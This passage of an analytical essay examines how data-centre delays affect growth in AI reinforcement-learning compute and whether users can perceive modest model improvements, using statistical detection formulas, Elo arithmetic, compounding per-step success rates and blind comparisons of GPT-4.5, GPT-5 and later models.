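The actual total could also be well above or below the expected one. If the 10 GW were ten independent projects of 1 GW each, the first total of 5.7 GW would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 GW. But a freeze like the one in Texas, a shortage of gas turbines or a fall in AI revenue would stop many projects at once, so very high and very low totals are both more likely than this calculation implies.

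### When recent speed justifies a higher estimate

Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. xAI had projected that Colossus 2 would reach a gigawatt of site power in 12 months. It had 946 MW of IT power by June 2026, about 16 months after land clearing in February 2025. A forecast based on the average megaproject would have been badly wrong for this site.

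Forecasters have good reason to depart from the broad reference classes when they have physical evidence of progress. Finished roofs, installed cooling and running turbines rule out most of the ways announced projects fail. A developer's record also counts if its next project resembles the last. Amazon has already built 18 buildings at New Carlisle, and Epoch AI bases its date of March 2028 for the remaining ones on the pace of the first 16. That date is more credible than the same date would be for a developer with no such record.

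The fast builds are weaker evidence about projects that differ from them. Colossus 2 began with an existing building, and xAI placed its turbines across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Few sites offer both advantages. The record of fast builds also includes only projects that succeeded, so it is little evidence of how many others stalled. As Wang points out, projects due in 2025 began before the current shortages of labour and equipment, yet a quarter of them were late.

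It seems reasonable to assume that the two 2028 campuses, Hyperion and the full Fairwater Wisconsin site, will open, but to allow six months to a year for delays. Delays of two to four months were typical for sites within about eight months of their target. These two are further away, and one missing power plant can delay a site by most of a year, as happened at Prometheus.

### Delay and cancellation

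Delays and cancellations affect RL differently. Suppose a developer has 2 GW and expects another 6 GW at the start of 2028, which would quadruple its capacity. If all of it arrives a year late, the developer spends 2028 with a quarter of the planned compute, a loss of 0.6 orders of magnitude, and then catches up. If half of the new capacity never arrives, the developer has 5 GW instead of 8 GW, a smaller loss of 0.2 orders of magnitude that lasts until it replaces the missing capacity.

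A late site may also open with better chips. If the developer hasn't yet bought its hardware, a year's delay at the recent rate of improvement means about 1.4 times as much compute from the same power. A cancellation by one company may not reduce the industry's total capacity. OpenAI dropped its plan to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 GW and moved that capacity to other locations, and Microsoft then took over the adjacent 900 MW site.

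A developer can make up for some of these losses by running rollouts at several smaller sites, so a late campus may slow RL mainly by delaying the larger pre-trained model that RL starts from.

Even large shortfalls in compute cause fairly short delays. If only 57% of a developer's planned compute arrives, as in the first forecast above, the shortfall is about a quarter of an order of magnitude. At fourfold growth a year, that is a delay of about five months.

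Construction delays, like safety holds, slow growth only if they keep getting longer. If each year's planned construction takes 15 months instead of 12, fourfold annual growth falls to about threefold, and a tenfold increase takes 2.1 years instead of 1.7. Longer waits for power and more local moratoriums would both tend to lengthen the delays.

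## Whether users would notice a modest gain

The argument for a slowdown ends by claiming that the remaining growth in RL compute will produce improvements too small for users to notice. Blind tests suggest that this is often true of ordinary conversation, where people have sometimes preferred the older model. It is less true of long tasks, because a small gain at each step can determine whether the whole task succeeds. Companies can also profit from improvements that users don't notice, so users' lack of enthusiasm is weak evidence that scaling will stop.

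### Measurable, perceptible and valuable gains

A gain is measurable if a large enough test can distinguish it from chance, and perceptible if people can detect it in ordinary use. It is valuable if it saves someone time or money, or lets them do something they would pay for.

*Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), an audit of product recommendations by language models, reports that replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 raised the rate at which the most prominent items appeared by 0.59 percentage points (95% interval 0.24 to 0.94). That is one more appearance in about 170 opportunities. The change is measurable, but no shopper would notice it, though a brand with millions of potential customers might find it valuable.

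Users also notice changes that capability tests in mathematics and coding don't measure, such as a loss of warmth. Many complained about GPT-5's colder manner within hours of its release.

In psychology, the just-noticeable difference is the smallest change in a stimulus that a person detects at least half the time. For many senses it is a roughly constant fraction of the starting level, so someone who can just feel 20 grams added to one kilogram would need about 200 grams added to ten kilograms. Comparing AI models is harder than comparing weights, because users can't perceive a success rate directly and have to infer it from a series of good and bad answers.

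### How many tasks it takes to tell

Suppose that an old model succeeds at 80% of a user's tasks and a new one at 84%. The number of tasks needed with each model to tell them apart is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] ÷ (p2 − p1)²

where p1 and p2 are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which is the usual standard. Here the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1344) ÷ 0.0016, or about 1,440 tasks with each model. Someone who sets ten tasks a day would need almost five months with each. After only 20 tasks with each, the worse model would be ahead about 30% of the time. A jump from 80% to 90% is much easier to detect and takes about 200 tasks.

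Researchers need fewer tasks if they give both models the same ones, so *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing results question by question. If the new model succeeds where the old one fails on 7% of tasks, and the reverse happens on 3%, about 480 shared tasks are enough to detect the gain. Researchers can also ask each question many times and average the results. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this can reveal differences several times smaller, but few users average repeated answers or test both models on the same tasks.

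Even published rankings often separate models by less than the noise. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing test results, re-analysed one public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

Preference leaderboards have a similar problem. They show people two anonymous answers, ask which is better, and convert the votes into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. If one model leads another by d points, the expected share of comparisons it wins is

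1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. With a 35-point lead, it wins only about 55% of comparisons, and it takes about 780 votes to distinguish that rate from an even split by the same standard as before.

Preferences can be split even after a very large improvement. *On GPT-4.5*, by thezvi, quotes the podcaster Nathan Labenz as saying that the original GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 only 70% to 30%. That corresponds to about 147 Elo points. Many questions are easy enough for both models that the better one's advantage doesn't show.

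### How small gains add up over a long task

If a task has 50 steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and any error ruins the result, the chance of finishing is 0.95^50, or about 8%. At 97% per step it is 22%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, express the same relation as a length. With success rate p per step, the number of steps that a model completes half the time is

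H = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

A model may not be worth using even if it becomes more likely to finish a task. If the task takes a person an hour, checking the model's attempt takes 15 minutes, and the person does the work by hand whenever the attempt fails, then delegating saves, on average, 60 minutes times the success rate, minus the 15 minutes spent checking.

| Success per step | 50-step tasks finished | Steps completed half the time | Average time saved |
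|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 14 | −10 minutes |
| 97% | 22% | 23 | −2 minutes |
| 98% | 36% | 34 | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 61% | 69 | 21 minutes |

The improvement from 95% to 97% nearly triples the number of finished tasks, and a regular user might well notice it. Delegation still wastes time at 97%, but becomes worthwhile at 98%.

Sinha and colleagues tested models on long tasks by giving them a dictionary of words with numbers attached and telling them which numbers to add to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, only accurate repetition. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. The formula gives error rates per step of at most 0.03% for GPT-5 and about 0.16% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Both would have scored almost 100% on a test of single steps.

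The same experiment shows a much larger gap between DeepSeek-V3 and its RL-trained successor, R1. V3 failed within four steps when it had to answer without reasoning first, while R1 completed more than 100. Part of the gap again comes from R1's longer thinking.

The formula assumes that steps fail independently and at a constant rate, and that the model never recovers from an error. These assumptions are not quite true. When Sinha and colleagues planted errors in a model's record of its earlier steps, it made more errors in later ones, which lowers its chance of finishing the task. They found that recent reasoning models were unaffected, however. Coding agents often run tests and repair their own mistakes, which raises their chance of finishing.

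Errors may also be concentrated in particular tasks. In the extreme case, a model fails every step of 5% of its tasks and no steps of the others. Its average per step is still 95%, but it finishes 95% of the tasks instead of 8%. Raising the average to 97% would then add only two percentage points to the share of tasks it finishes. The compounding argument is therefore much weaker when errors come from a few steps the model cannot do than when they are scattered slips.

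### When a failing task begins to work

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that AI agents fail at a constant rate during long tasks. If so, the task length a model manages 80% of the time should be about a third of the length it manages half the time. METR had measured a larger difference in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), where the 80% lengths were a quarter to a sixth of the 50% lengths. After further analysis by Gus Hamilton, Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and concluded that the risk of failure seems to fall as a task proceeds.

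That conclusion may be premature. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the same results could arise if each task had its own constant risk and some tasks were harder than others of the same length. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that the model either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

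Users are much more likely to notice an improvement that takes this all-or-nothing form. Suppose a model completes 50 of 100 tasks and its successor completes 54. If each task had a 50% chance of success before and has a 54% chance now, nobody who tries a few of them will see a change. If four tasks went from never working to always working, a person whose job includes one of them will notice at once. If they try that task five times with each model, five failures with the old one and five successes with the new one would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The other 96 tasks would be unchanged, so most users would see no improvement.

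Some users will keep checking a model's results until it succeeds at a task nearly every time. It is unclear how close models are to that point. Ord notes that two curves fit METR's data about equally well, but the task length for 99% reliability is 20 times as long under one as under the other.

### Blind comparisons of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scaled up pre-training instead of RL. *Introducing GPT-4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that it scored 36.7% on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, and 71.4% on the science test GPQA, compared with 53.6%. Human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% of three types of query, which corresponds to leads of about 50 to 95 Elo points.

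The public response to GPT-4.5 was mixed. Fortune (2025) quotes a critic who called it "a nothing burger", while Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena* reports that it led much of the main preference leaderboard. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thought everything about it was roughly 20% better. But when he posted pairs of unlabelled answers to five prompts, the public preferred the older model's answer to four of them. Five prompts are too few to establish which model is better, and Karpathy worried that such informal tests use too few examples and that people tend to see what they expect in them.

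GPT-5, released that August, did no better than GPT-4o in a blind test of personal conversation. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations to AI developers, had 490 paid evaluators hold 850 conversations on subjects such as life advice and venting. They preferred GPT-4o in 48%, GPT-5 in 43%, and neither in 9%. If people liked the models equally, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eight, though Surge AI calls the preference clear. VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of users who posted their results from a public blind-comparison website preferred GPT-5, but those users may not be typical.

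Both tests used versions of GPT-5 without extended reasoning, so they left out much of what the model had learned through RL. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* tested both the chat and reasoning versions by inserting blind comparisons into people's real conversations. After adjustment for writing style, the chat version tied for first, while the reasoning version ranked 14th at low reasoning effort, 19th at medium and 21st at high. Annotators wrote prompts for a separate test, in which the reasoning version won only 31% of 80 comparisons with GPT-4.1, an older model without extended reasoning.

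This is good evidence that users don't always prefer answers from a model that does better on benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about RL itself, because the three effort levels came from the same trained model. OpenAI had also built the reasoning version mainly for programming and long tasks. Scale AI found no clear improvement on coding prompts, but a coding question in a chat window is very different from several hours of work on a software project.

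### Rising standards and flattering leaderboards

People's standards can rise as fast as the models improve. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed votes on Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two anonymous answers and can reject both as bad. From May 2023 to August 2024, the average model on the site gained 245 Elo points, enough to beat its predecessor about 78% of the time. Yet visitors rejected both answers in 19.4% of comparisons at the start and 20.6% at the end.

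Chen and colleagues examined 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed. Across 14 pairs with enough early and late votes, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. Individual visitors became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. Differences in the prompts' language, subject and difficulty explained little of the trend. In 2024, visitors still picked the stronger model about as often as before, so they had not become worse at comparing models.

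The data end just before o1 appeared, but the effect probably continued. Because of it, a survey of people's satisfaction with AI could show no change during years of rapid progress. Side-by-side comparisons avoid this problem but have others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena had let a few large developers test several models privately and publish only the best result. In a simulation, picking the best of ten variants raised the top score by about 100 points, nearly three times a 35-point lead. Karpathy also believes that developers have trained their models to win votes on the site.

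### Casual users, programmers and researchers

People who ask short everyday questions would notice a modest gain least. A reviewer for Android Authority asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 whether lime could replace lemon in a recipe, and the main difference was that GPT-5's answer was curt. When the same reviewer asked for a web app, GPT-5's looked like a real website, while GPT-4o's looked like a starting point. This is one person's experience, but it fits how developers use RL. They train models on tasks that a program or a rubric can grade, and there is little left to improve in answers to simple questions that models already handle well.

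People may also not notice RL because they don't use the models that received most of it. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7% with GPT-5's release, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24% (quoted by Willison). Before then, most people's impression of ChatGPT came from GPT-4o, so a year of progress in reasoning had barely affected it.

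People who give models long tasks reacted more strongly to the main releases of 2026. *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, which collects users' opinions, judged GPT-5.4 a clear advance on GPT-5.2. Axios reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap" when it was released in September. In first-day posts collected by the newsletter Latent Space, early testers mostly praised its computer use, 3D design and work on long projects. One sceptic estimated that it was only 5–10% better for general use and cost about 75% more per task.

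Both views can be right. The software company Cognition found Astra almost as good as Claude Fable 5 at coding, at 64% lower cost, and a programmer who pays by the task would notice the saving immediately. For office work, the testing company Artificial Analysis reported that Astra scored about 80 Elo points above GPT-5.6 Sol on one set of professional tasks and about 80 below it on another. Astra would therefore win about 61% of comparisons with Sol on the first set and 39% on the second. These are launch-day reports, some from people with early access, so they can't show how opinion settled after months of use.

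Newer models can be worse at a particular job. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested successive versions of several models on judging whether search results were relevant. Google's Gemini Flash Lite improved steadily, but Alibaba's small Qwen models peaked at version 2.5 under one method and then declined. A company that uses a model only for this task might see no gain, or a decline, from an upgrade that raised the developer's headline scores. Scale AI's head of product for RL environments told Kantrowitz that models were diverging as laboratories chose different fields to pursue, so users' experiences may increasingly differ.

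Researchers may notice smaller improvements than other users do, because one success can make up for many failures. Epoch AI gave Astra 68 unsolved problems of the kind posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it solved two. No earlier model had solved any, and each solution was new mathematics, though a 3% score would be useless for homework.

### From perception to investment

Suppose most users can't tell the next model from the current one. That would stop scaling only if they also refused to pay for the next model, developers ran short of money as a result, and developers had no other reason to continue.

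The first condition is plausible for consumers whose everyday questions already get good answers. But even consumers who wouldn't notice an improvement may leave if the product never improves. Chen and colleagues conclude that people will think an unchanged product is getting worse, because their standards rise with the best models available.

Small gains also accumulate. Four successive gains of 35 Elo points add up to 140, at which point the newest model would win 69% of comparisons with the original. A 140-point lead is almost as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A user who upgrades each time might never notice a single step, but would notice going back to the original model.

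A gain can be worth paying for even if a business's staff and customers never notice it. Suppose a company uses a model to handle a million support requests a month. If the success rate rises from 80% to 84%, the model resolves 40,000 more requests. At $5 of staff time each, that saves $200,000 a month. The company can also verify the gain easily, because it can collect 1,440 results for each model in about two hours. Each customer contacts support only a few times a year, which is too rarely to notice the difference.

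Developers also use their own models, and they benefit if a better model runs more experiments successfully or finds more efficient training methods. This benefit may already be large if METR is right in its tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Developers can measure the benefit themselves, and it gives them a reason to continue scaling that doesn't depend on users' impressions. They would still need revenue or investors to pay for the chips.

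GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a real case of the inference. Two former employees told Fortune that OpenAI had intended the model to be GPT-5 but never saw the across-the-board improvement that the name required. When it came out, OpenAI warned that it was so expensive to run that the company might not keep offering it to software developers. OpenAI then shifted more effort to RL on smaller models. So a costly model with modest gains did lead a developer to stop scaling in one direction for a while. But OpenAI had already judged the model disappointing before the public saw it, and it responded by using the compute differently.
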